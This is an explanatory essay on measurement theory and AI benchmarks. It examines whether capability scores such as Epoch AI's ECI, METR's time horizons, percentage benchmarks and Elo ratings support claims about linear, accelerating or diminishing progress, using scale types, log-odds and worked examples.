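# Whether AI capability scores support claims about returns to intelligence

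## What the claims assert and what kind of scale each one needs

An AI capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model performs on a set of tasks. Research groups and AI companies publish many kinds. The simplest is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Other scores rate models by their results in head-to-head contests, combine dozens of benchmarks into one index, or estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete.

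People plot these scores against release dates, or against the computing power used in training, and conclude from the shape of the line that progress is linear, that it has sped up, that returns are diminishing or that capability has doubled. Forecasters build on such conclusions. Arguments about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway in which AI systems take over building better AI systems, often depend on whether each gain in capability makes the next one easier or harder to get. But a claim about the shape of a line assumes something about the axis, for instance that ten points near the bottom of the scale represent the same gain in capability as ten points near the top. For most scores, nobody has shown this. Measurement theory, a field that grew up around tests of human sensation and ability, offers a way to check which claims a given scale can support.

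### The same models on two scales

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that it fits to results on many benchmarks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Six models have these scores:

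| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

The index values come from Epoch AI, and the first five time horizons come from METR (2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Later models are harder to place. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are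 improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The models from 2025 and 2026 lie fairly close to a straight line on a chart of the ECI. Epoch AI describes the frontier, meaning the best score that any model has reached by a given date, as advancing linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. On a chart of time horizons in minutes, the same models follow a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply. METR fits an exponential to this curve and puts the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023. Whether someone who had seen only one of these charts would call progress steady or explosive therefore depends on which chart it was.

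Both charts report their own scores accurately, and they show roughly the same trend on different vertical scales. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. (In the table above, the figure is closer to 4 points per doubling, since GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 differ by 28.8 points and 7.7 doublings.) An index that rises by equal steps as the time horizon doubles behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, and a chart of time horizons on a logarithmic axis is nearly straight. More data of the same sort would therefore not show which chart represents capability correctly. That depends on whether equal steps of capability correspond to equal numbers of index points, equal numbers of minutes, or neither.

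### Two meanings of "returns to intelligence"

The phrase "returns to intelligence" can mean how much more output, such as research, software or revenue, results from a given gain in capability. It can also mean how much capability a developer gains from a given increase in inputs, such as ten times the computing power for training. Returns can increase in one sense and diminish in the other.

Capability is the middle link in this chain, and a hypothetical example shows how much its scale matters. A developer trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power. They score 10, 20 and 30 on capability and earn $1 million, $2 million and $4 million a month. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points, so returns from computing power to capability appear constant per tenfold increase. The second 10-point gain adds more revenue than the first, so returns from capability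 to revenue appear to increase. If the third model's score is changed from 30 to 40, the models stay in the same order, but the second tenfold increase in computing power now adds 20 points, and revenue is exactly proportional to capability. Increasing returns now appear between computing power and capability instead of between capability and revenue, although the models and their earnings are the same. The relation between computing power and revenue is also unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the capability score.

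### The claims

"Model A is better than model B" ranks the two models without specifying how far apart they are. "Gains are linear" means that capability grows by the same amount in each equal period, or with each equal increase in some input. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year is a claim of this kind. "Returns are diminishing" can mean either that equal additions of input yield smaller and smaller gains in capability, or that equal gains in capability yield smaller and smaller additions to output.

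"Progress has sped up" means that capability rose by more per year after some date than before it. Epoch AI has also published this claim, using the ECI. "Capability has doubled" is the most demanding of the five claims, because "twice as much" means twice as far from zero, so the speaker needs some idea of what zero capability would be.

### Scale types

The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His 1946 paper, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens argued that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by how freely the numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent.

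- On a nominal scale the numbers are labels, like those on football shirts, and any relabelling that keeps the players distinct will do.
- On an ordinal scale the numbers carry only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any order-preserving transformation, meaning any rule that renumbers the scale without changing the order, gives an equally good scale, even if it stretches some regions and squeezes others.
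- An interval scale has equal units and an arbitrary zero. Celsius is one. The only changes allowed are those of the form x′ = ax + b with a positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, as length, mass and duration do. One may only multiply by a positive constant, as in going from inches to centimetres.

Each scale type permits certain changes to its numbers, which measurement theorists call admissible transformations. The wider the range of these transformations, the fewer conclusions the numbers support.

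Temperature shows the difference between interval and ratio scales. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius does not make a room twice as hot, since the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero, and in kelvins the rise is from 283 to 293, an increase of about 3.5%.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this idea into a general test. They define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if every admissible transformation leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. Their example also uses temperatures. If yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. A statement about the ratio of two temperatures therefore fails the test, while a statement about the ratio of two temperature differences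 passes. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and this ratio is the same in Celsius.

"Meaningless" is a technical term here. Suppes and Zinnes point out that a statement that names its scale, such as "the ratio of the two temperatures is 1.10 in Fahrenheit", is true or false, even though it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Similarly, "Opus 4.6 scores 5 points more than Opus 4.5 on the ECI" is true and anyone can check it. The problem arises when a speaker leaves out the scale and makes the claim about capability.

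The test gives each of the five claims a minimum requirement:

| Claim | What has to hold | Weakest scale that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | A's number is higher | Ordinal |
| Gains are linear | Equal periods or inputs bring equal gains | Interval |
| Returns are diminishing | Equal steps on one axis bring shrinking steps on the other | Interval |
| Progress has sped up | Gain per year is larger than before | Interval, with an exception for sharp turns |
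| Capability has doubled | The new value is twice the old, from a true zero | Ratio |

The two claims about returns and linearity also need a suitable scale on the other axis. Time, money and computing power are suitable because each has a true zero and equal units.

A claim about a scale's type needs evidence, because a researcher who assumes a type has already made empirical assumptions about the variable (Narens 1981). For mass, a balance provides that evidence. Stevens thought the case was weaker for human intelligence, which he wrote that psychologists assess on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". He did not want to ban averages and other statistics that assume equal units, because they often led to useful results, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

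*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes leaderboard positions as ordinal, and training time, energy use and number of parameters as ratio scales. Its example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of questions together. The ECI is an actual score of roughly this design, and Epoch AI treats it as an interval scale. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It set the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had picked 30 and 50, Opus 4.6 would score 17% above o3 instead of 5%. Percentage comparisons of ECI scores therefore fail the test on Epoch AI's own account of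 the scale. Comparisons of gains pass only if the index has equal units and does more than rank models.

### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Most capability scores start from success rates, which can reasonably be expressed on more than one scale. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 0. Log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to chances of about 73%, 88% and 95%, and log-odds of −1 to about 27%. Each one-unit increase in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

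The curve that turns log-odds x back into a probability is the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A logistic curve converts a number x into a probability and is shaped like a flattened S. It stays close to zero when x is very negative, climbs most steeply at 50%, and flattens again as it approaches 100%, which it never reaches. To model test results, test designers subtract the question's difficulty from the model's ability, then multiply the difference by a number for how sharply success depends on ability. The result is x. A curve assumed for this purpose is called a link function because it links a latent trait, meaning an ability that can't be observed directly, to results that can be counted. Both the ECI and the time horizon rely on a logistic curve. METR measures a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, and the time horizon is the human working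 time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model starts at 50% on some benchmark and each yearly successor gains one unit of log-odds. In percentages, the gains are 23 points, then 15, then 7, which looks like diminishing returns. In log-odds, progress is a straight line. Both scales describe the same answers and rank the models in the same order. Someone might prefer log-odds because percentages have a ceiling that squeezes gains near the top, but that is an argument about which scale suits capability, and it doesn't follow from the answers alone.

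### What an order-preserving renumbering leaves intact

In the pessimistic case, scores show only the order of models' capabilities. Let s(t) be the best score any model has reached by time t, and let f be any smooth, strictly increasing function. Replacing s(t) with f(s(t)) renumbers the scores but preserves their order. A claim that holds for every choice of f doesn't require a scale with equal units, and many claims meet this condition.

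Order is the obvious example. If A scores higher than B, then f(A) is higher than f(B).

Renumbering the scale also leaves dates unchanged. If the frontier reached a score of 150 in August 2025, it reached f(150) on the new scale in the same month. The lag between two developers is therefore unchanged too. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI reached 150 with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the Chinese developer Z.ai passed that level with GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. The lag at that level is eight months on either scale, give or take the error in the scores. If a later lag between two such developers is four months, the follower has partly caught up in time, and we can measure this without a unit of capability.

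Comparisons of inputs also don't depend on how capability levels are numbered. If an older training method needed ten units of computing power to reach some level and a newer method needs one, the requirement has fallen tenfold under any numbering, because renumbering the levels doesn't change whether two systems are at the same level.

Rates of progress are less simple. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the renumbered score is

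d/dt f(s(t)) = f′(s(t)) · s′(t).

The factor f′(s(t)) measures how much the renumbering stretches the scale at the score s(t), and it varies along the scale. But suppose the trend has a kink at time t₀, when the frontier score is s₀ and its rate of increase changes from v₁ to v₂. Both slopes occur at the same score, so the renumbering multiplies them by the same factor, giving f′(s₀)·v₁ and f′(s₀)·v₂. Their ratio is still v₂/v₁. "Progress became 2.3 times as fast at this moment" can therefore be a meaningful statement about a score without equal units.

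That derivation depends on measuring the slopes just before and just after the date. Epoch AI reports rates of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If the frontier had switched instantly from one rate to the other at a score of 130, the slope ratio, which is the rate after the date divided by the rate before it, would be 2.33. Renumbering the scale with a function that doubles every 5 points and equals 1 at a score of 130 roughly turns the index into a time horizon. The new score climbs from 0.44 to 1 in the year before the switch and from 1 to 6.96 in the year after, so its average rate grows more than tenfold. The ratio falls to 2.6 with windows of one month on each side and to 2.4 with windows of one week, and it approaches 2.33 as the windows shrink further. Real frontiers move only when somebody releases a better model, so analysts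 always estimate slopes over months or years, and over such periods the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered.

The renumbering f must also be smooth at s₀. If it has a corner there, with slope a below and slope b above, the ratio becomes (b/a)·(v₂/v₁), and the trend can appear to change speed when it hasn't. A test could have such a corner where one set of questions replaces another.

The chain rule argument also applies when the two slopes come from different developers or different dates. If two companies reach the same score in different years, we can compare how fast each company's score was changing at that point, because the stretching factor is again the same for both.

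### What it destroys

Curvature does not hold up. Differentiating a second time gives

d²/dt² f(s(t)) = f″(s(t)) · s′(t)² + f′(s(t)) · s″(t).

The first term depends on how f bends, and since f may bend either way, this term can outweigh the second. If f is the inverse of s, any smooth, steadily rising trend becomes a straight line, and a further renumbering can turn that line into any other rising curve. On an ordinal scale, then, "linear", "exponential" and "levelling off" do not describe different facts about a single trend. But the same renumbering must apply to all the models, so it cannot turn a growing lag between two developers into a constant one.

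GPT-4, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, three of the models in the first table, rank in the same order on the ECI and on METR's time horizon. For these models, each score can therefore be treated as a renumbering of the other that keeps the order.

| | GPT-4 to o3 | o3 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 2.09 years | 0.81 years |
| Gain in ECI | 20.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Gain in ECI per year | 10.0 points | 9.8 points |
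| Gain in time horizon | 118 minutes | 599 minutes |
| Gain in time horizon per year | 56 minutes | 742 minutes |

Progress on the ECI was almost exactly linear, at about 10 points a year both from GPT-4 to o3 and from o3 to Opus 4.6, but progress in minutes of time horizon became 13 times as fast. Which gain is larger also depends on the measure, since the step from GPT-4 to o3 is larger in ECI points but smaller in minutes. The time horizon for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, but this reversal holds even at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, where the gain over o3 is still 197 minutes. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, progress accelerated modestly, from 2.4 a year to 3.2.

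The scores also don't support the claim that capability "doubled" on their own. Opus 4.6 has six times the time horizon of o3, but its index score is 5% higher. The factor of six is valid for minutes, which form a ratio scale. It applies to capability only if someone shows that capability is proportional to minutes.

Which group has the higher average can also depend on the scale. If one company owns GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 and another owns two copies of o3, the second has the higher average ECI (147.1 against 140.6), but the first has the higher average time horizon (about 6 hours against 2).

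An arbitrary renumbering is the worst case, and people often know a little more than the order. Most would agree that the gap between GPT-4 and o3 is wider than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, even if they could not say by how much. Suppes and Zinnes show that such judgements constrain the numbers very little when there are few objects, but much more when there are many. If three objects are ranked, the upper gap is known to be wider, and the lower two objects are set at 1 and 1.5, the third can still have any value above 2. With 20 or more objects and a ranking of all the gaps between them, the numbers come close to an interval scale, provided that no gap is far out of proportion to the rest. For AI models, this would require a ranking of gaps that people accept for reasons other than the scores, and no such ranking exists.

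### From the score to what people care about

A claim about AI capability usually involves two inferences. The first goes from the score to what the test samples, for example from a time horizon to a model's ability to do self-contained software tasks. The second goes from that ability to whatever the speaker has in mind, such as usefulness to a company or the power to speed up AI research.

For comparison, a learner driver who answers 45 out of 50 questions correctly on the written test probably knows the rules of the road better than one who answers 30 correctly, and is probably the safer driver too. The first learner gave one and a half times as many correct answers, and that ratio is meaningful because it compares counts. Suppes and Zinnes class counting as an absolute scale, which is stricter than a ratio scale because neither the unit nor the zero can be chosen. But it doesn't follow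 that the first learner knows the rules one and a half times as well, or is one and a half times as safe.

Let a be the ability that the test samples, f(a) the score, and g(a) the thing of interest. If f and g both increase with a, a higher score goes with more of the thing of interest, whatever the exact shapes of the functions. For equal gains in the score to mean equal gains in the thing of interest, g(a) must be a linear function of f(a). This holds if f and g are both linear, or if their curvatures happen to cancel. For a doubling of the score to mean a doubling of the thing of interest, the line must also pass through zero. Claims about size therefore depend on the exact forms of f and g, and nobody has a theory of AI capability that supplies them.

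METR's revision of its own test shows how the order of models can stay the same while the gaps between them change. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, changed or removed some of the old ones, and re-estimated many models on new software. Seven models in its comparison have both an old and a new estimate, and their order is the same in both. But GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times that of the original GPT-4 on the old tasks and is 61 times on the new ones. Measured in doublings, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 on the old tasks and is smaller on the new ones. Some of this is noise, but METR also thinks it likely that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean that the relation between ability and score has changed shape.

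Even time is an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon is therefore much easier to achieve from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

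The second inference is weaker still. METR stresses that an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are well specified, software can grade them, and the human times come from people new to the project. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score, and METR found that its AI agents did worse on messier tasks. A model with a longer time horizon is still likely to be more useful at work, but measuring how much more useful would require studies of work itself.

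Perrier points out that even an ordinal scale has two requirements. Any two systems must be comparable, and if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. If each of two models beats the other at some tasks, they are not comparable unless someone decides how to weigh the tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come close to such a case. Their ECI scores are practically the same, with GPT-5 ahead by 0.03 points. Opus 4.5's time horizon is one and a half times as long as GPT-5's, but the confidence intervals for the two horizons overlap widely. Both models clearly rank above GPT-4.

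## Percentage scores: how the choice of questions shapes the curve

How quickly a percentage score rises depends on how fast models improve and on how many questions the test's designers wrote at each difficulty level.

Suppose that every question has a definite difficulty, and that a model answers it correctly whenever its ability is at least that high. The model's score is then the share of questions whose difficulty is at or below its ability. When its ability improves, the score rises by the share of questions that lie between the old ability and the new one, so the same improvement can raise the score a lot or very little, depending on how many questions the designers wrote in that range.

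In this example, a developer releases one model a year for five years, and each model is one level more able than the last. Each of the three tests has 100 questions.

| Test | Questions at levels 1 to 5 | Scores of the five models | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 15, 25, 45 | 5%, 15%, 30%, 55%, 100% | Accelerating |
| B | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | Steady |
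| C | 45, 25, 15, 10, 5 | 45%, 70%, 85%, 95%, 100% | Flattening |

The models and their order are the same on all three tests. The levels in the example are equally far apart by assumption, but nobody knows whether they are on a real test. A flattening curve could therefore come from slowing progress, from a shortage of hard questions, or from both.

Real questions don't have such sharp thresholds. If the chance of success on question i follows a logistic curve in the model's ability a minus the question's difficulty dᵢ, the expected score on N questions is

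S(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − dᵢ))).

The slope of this curve is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's chance of success on question i. A question contributes 0.25 when that chance is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. Changes in the percentage score therefore come mainly from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

When a test covers several skills, the mix of questions can even change which model scores higher. Suppose model A correctly answers 90% of algebra questions and 50% of geometry questions, while model B correctly answers 60% and 90%. On a test that is 70% algebra and 30% geometry, A scores 78% and B scores 69%. If those proportions are reversed, A scores 62% and B scores 81%.

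### Floors and ceilings

When nearly all the questions are too hard or too easy for the models, the score stops responding to improvement. The best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, went from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in less than two years. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a model gets one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and reached 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

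Meanwhile AI began to settle famous open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom list several from 2026 in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns inverting polynomial maps. He had found it with Claude Fable 5. Such results can't raise a FrontierMath score, because the test contains only questions with known answers. A model that answers all of them gets 100%, whatever else it can do.

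FrontierMath Erdős is a newer test with the opposite problem. It has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, for at most $300 and within 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. One of the four was Fable 5, which had scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June, and neither score includes the counterexample it found in July.

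These low scores also depend on the spending limit. When Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, the model solved three more problems, each at a cost above $300. Related questions can also distort the score. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a single insight might settle all seven, though they would find this surprising. That would add about 10 percentage points to the score.

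Ceilings are common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best attainable score, and stagnant when the scores bunch together at a lower level. Their index doesn't separate the two because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. It also builds in a lot of noise by treating a 400-question test as if it had 20 questions. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. The count of 29 is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

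A single task can also have a ceiling. Many benchmarks for AI agents give full marks for matching a reference result and nothing extra for beating it. In the benchmarks that *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) rescored, between 4% and 71% of runs beat the reference. One of them, ALE-Bench, separates its top ten models into three tiers when scored by average contest performance but saturates under pass-or-fail marking. Partial credit for results below the reference didn't help.

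Some differences between models remain visible in their answers after their scores have converged. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates capability from transcripts of questions that the strongest models all answer correctly. Comparing transcripts in pairs gave better predictions than the baseline, but the advantage shrank on questions that more of the models could solve.

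### Small gains that compound

Near a ceiling, small differences in percentage can matter a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a task needs n steps in a row and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that the model completes half of the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Length completed half of the time |
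|---|---|
| 50% | 1 step |
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.5% | about 138 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% adds about six steps to the length of task a model can complete half the time, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69. For success rates near 100%, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the length starts at one step and doubles every year, the success rate per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, and a chart of step accuracy shows diminishing returns.

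*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. It notes that the rapid growth in METR's time horizons is compatible with shrinking gains in the success rate per step. The formula by itself only puts the success rate on a different scale, since each value of p corresponds to one length and a higher p always gives a longer one. Concluding that economic returns are not diminishing also requires assuming that economic value follows task length. Sinha and colleagues support this assumption by pointing out that employers often pay people for their time, but they state the conclusion conditionally.

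The experiment tested whether models can carry out a long plan when given both the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models from the same families lasted longer, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish, although the study tested at most four sizes per family.

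The experiment also showed that the independence assumption fails. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on, so a model completes fewer steps than its first-step accuracy would suggest. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when this history contained more errors. Very large models lost almost no accuracy when the history was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Errors in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering.

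In a separate test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratios between step counts are meaningful, so GPT-5 can be said to have managed about five times as many steps as Claude, but only on this task. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

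Other departures from the assumption let a model complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can still finish a task after an error. Uneven difficulty across tasks has a similar effect. If half of all tasks consist of steps that always succeed and the other half of steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average success rate per step is 99%, but the model completes 62% of 69-step tasks, not the 50% that the formula predicts. The formula explains why a small gain near the ceiling can matter, but to predict how long a task a model can complete, researchers have to measure its performance on long tasks.

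### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An earlier dispute involved the same arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On charts, scores stayed near chance across a range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

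*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and successive models get each digit right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. If only a fully correct answer counts and errors are independent, their scores are 0.03%, 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%. But the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly from 4 to 0.

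Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores rose sharply with model size on the longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by distance from the correct string, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a 100-question test. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and one that gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

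Later work disputed the conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against a model's average error in predicting its training text. It finds that performance on some tasks stays at chance until this error falls below a threshold, even under continuous scoring rules. It also criticises the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the score improves even though both models answer at chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the claim that the jumps vanish, pointing to tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation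 where it still finds discontinuities.

Scoring five-digit answers by exact match ranks models in the same order as scoring them by accuracy per digit, but it spaces the scores differently, so whether the ability to add appears suddenly depends on the choice of scale. Exact matching is a reasonable choice for someone who needs correct sums, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless. The choice doesn't change the model size at which half of the answers are correct. A truly flat stretch also stays flat, because models that tie on one scale tie on the other. The later replies are strongest where performance really stays at chance for a while, but the extra questions that Schaeffer and colleagues generated show that a short test can easily make a slow rise look flat.

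### Rankings when the questions change

Model rankings have changed less than scores when the questions change. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings were similar on the new version, but all scores were higher. Part of the rise from 40.7% to 94% therefore probably comes from fixing the test.

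In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Paul examined how changing the wording or kind of questions affects models' scores and rankings. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Scores fell on successor tests with a new structure. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, they fell from 93.9% on the Verified version to 77.8% on the Pro version, but the ranking stayed the same. The drop was far larger, from 84.6% to 0.37%, between ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. Scores that close to zero leave little room to rank models.

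A fall from 84.6% to 0.37% means that the models could solve most of one set of problems and almost none of another. It doesn't mean that they had lost almost all their ability, or that the new test was some 200 times as hard. Scores on the new test have since risen. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra reaches 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that preserves its earlier reasoning between requests. Models with equal scores can also differ greatly. Paul found two that both scored 100% but differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to paraphrasing.

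Model rankings are safe from a distortion only if it affects all models alike. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* makes this condition explicit. If one developer's training data included the test questions and a competitor's did not, the first developer's model could score higher without being better.

### Tests that people already accept

One practical argument for percentage scores is that schools and employers have long used them to judge people, which helps place people in jobs where they are productive. On this view, a test that people accept as a measure of human skill is a reasonable measure of AI skill too, even if nobody has shown that each point represents the same gain in skill.

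For many purposes, the order of the scores is enough. An employer who hires the best candidate, or everyone above a pass mark, needs nothing more. Comparisons with people can work the same way. In 2025 Epoch AI had about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts attempt 23 FrontierMath questions in eight teams, with four and a half hours and internet access. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined. Both comparisons would still hold if the scores were replaced with any other numbers in the same order.

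The defence is weaker for claims about the size of a gain. An exam can place people well even if the step from 50% to 60% is much easier than the step from 80% to 90%. Its usefulness also depends on a link that employers have observed between people's exam results and their work, which may not hold for models because they combine skills differently. A mathematician who could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier would presumably also be good at choosing research problems and explaining proofs to colleagues, but a model's score on the same questions is little evidence that it can do either.

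## Elo ratings: equal units of winning odds

A percentage score depends on the choice of questions. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, need no questions because they are calculated from the results of games between players. Where the method's assumptions hold, a given gap in ratings means the same odds of winning at the top of the scale as at the bottom, though it describes only those odds.

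If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is the logistic curve with base 10 instead of e. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 120 points means odds of two to one, because 400 × log₁₀ 2 is about 120. If a test question replaces one of the players, the formula becomes the Rasch model of psychometrics. A draw counts as half a win, so strictly speaking the formula predicts a player's average score. After each game the winner gains points and the loser loses points, with larger changes for more surprising results. At the step size that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses for top players, the winner of an even game gains 5 points, while a ten-to-one favourite who wins gains 0.9.

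The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds are then s_A/s_B, and a player with strength s has rating R = 400 log₁₀ s. Adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every strength by the same number. Ratings therefore form an interval scale, while strengths form a ratio scale, on which zero would mean always losing. A player with twice the strength of another has twice the odds against any third player, but having twice the rating doesn't correspond to any fixed ratio of odds.

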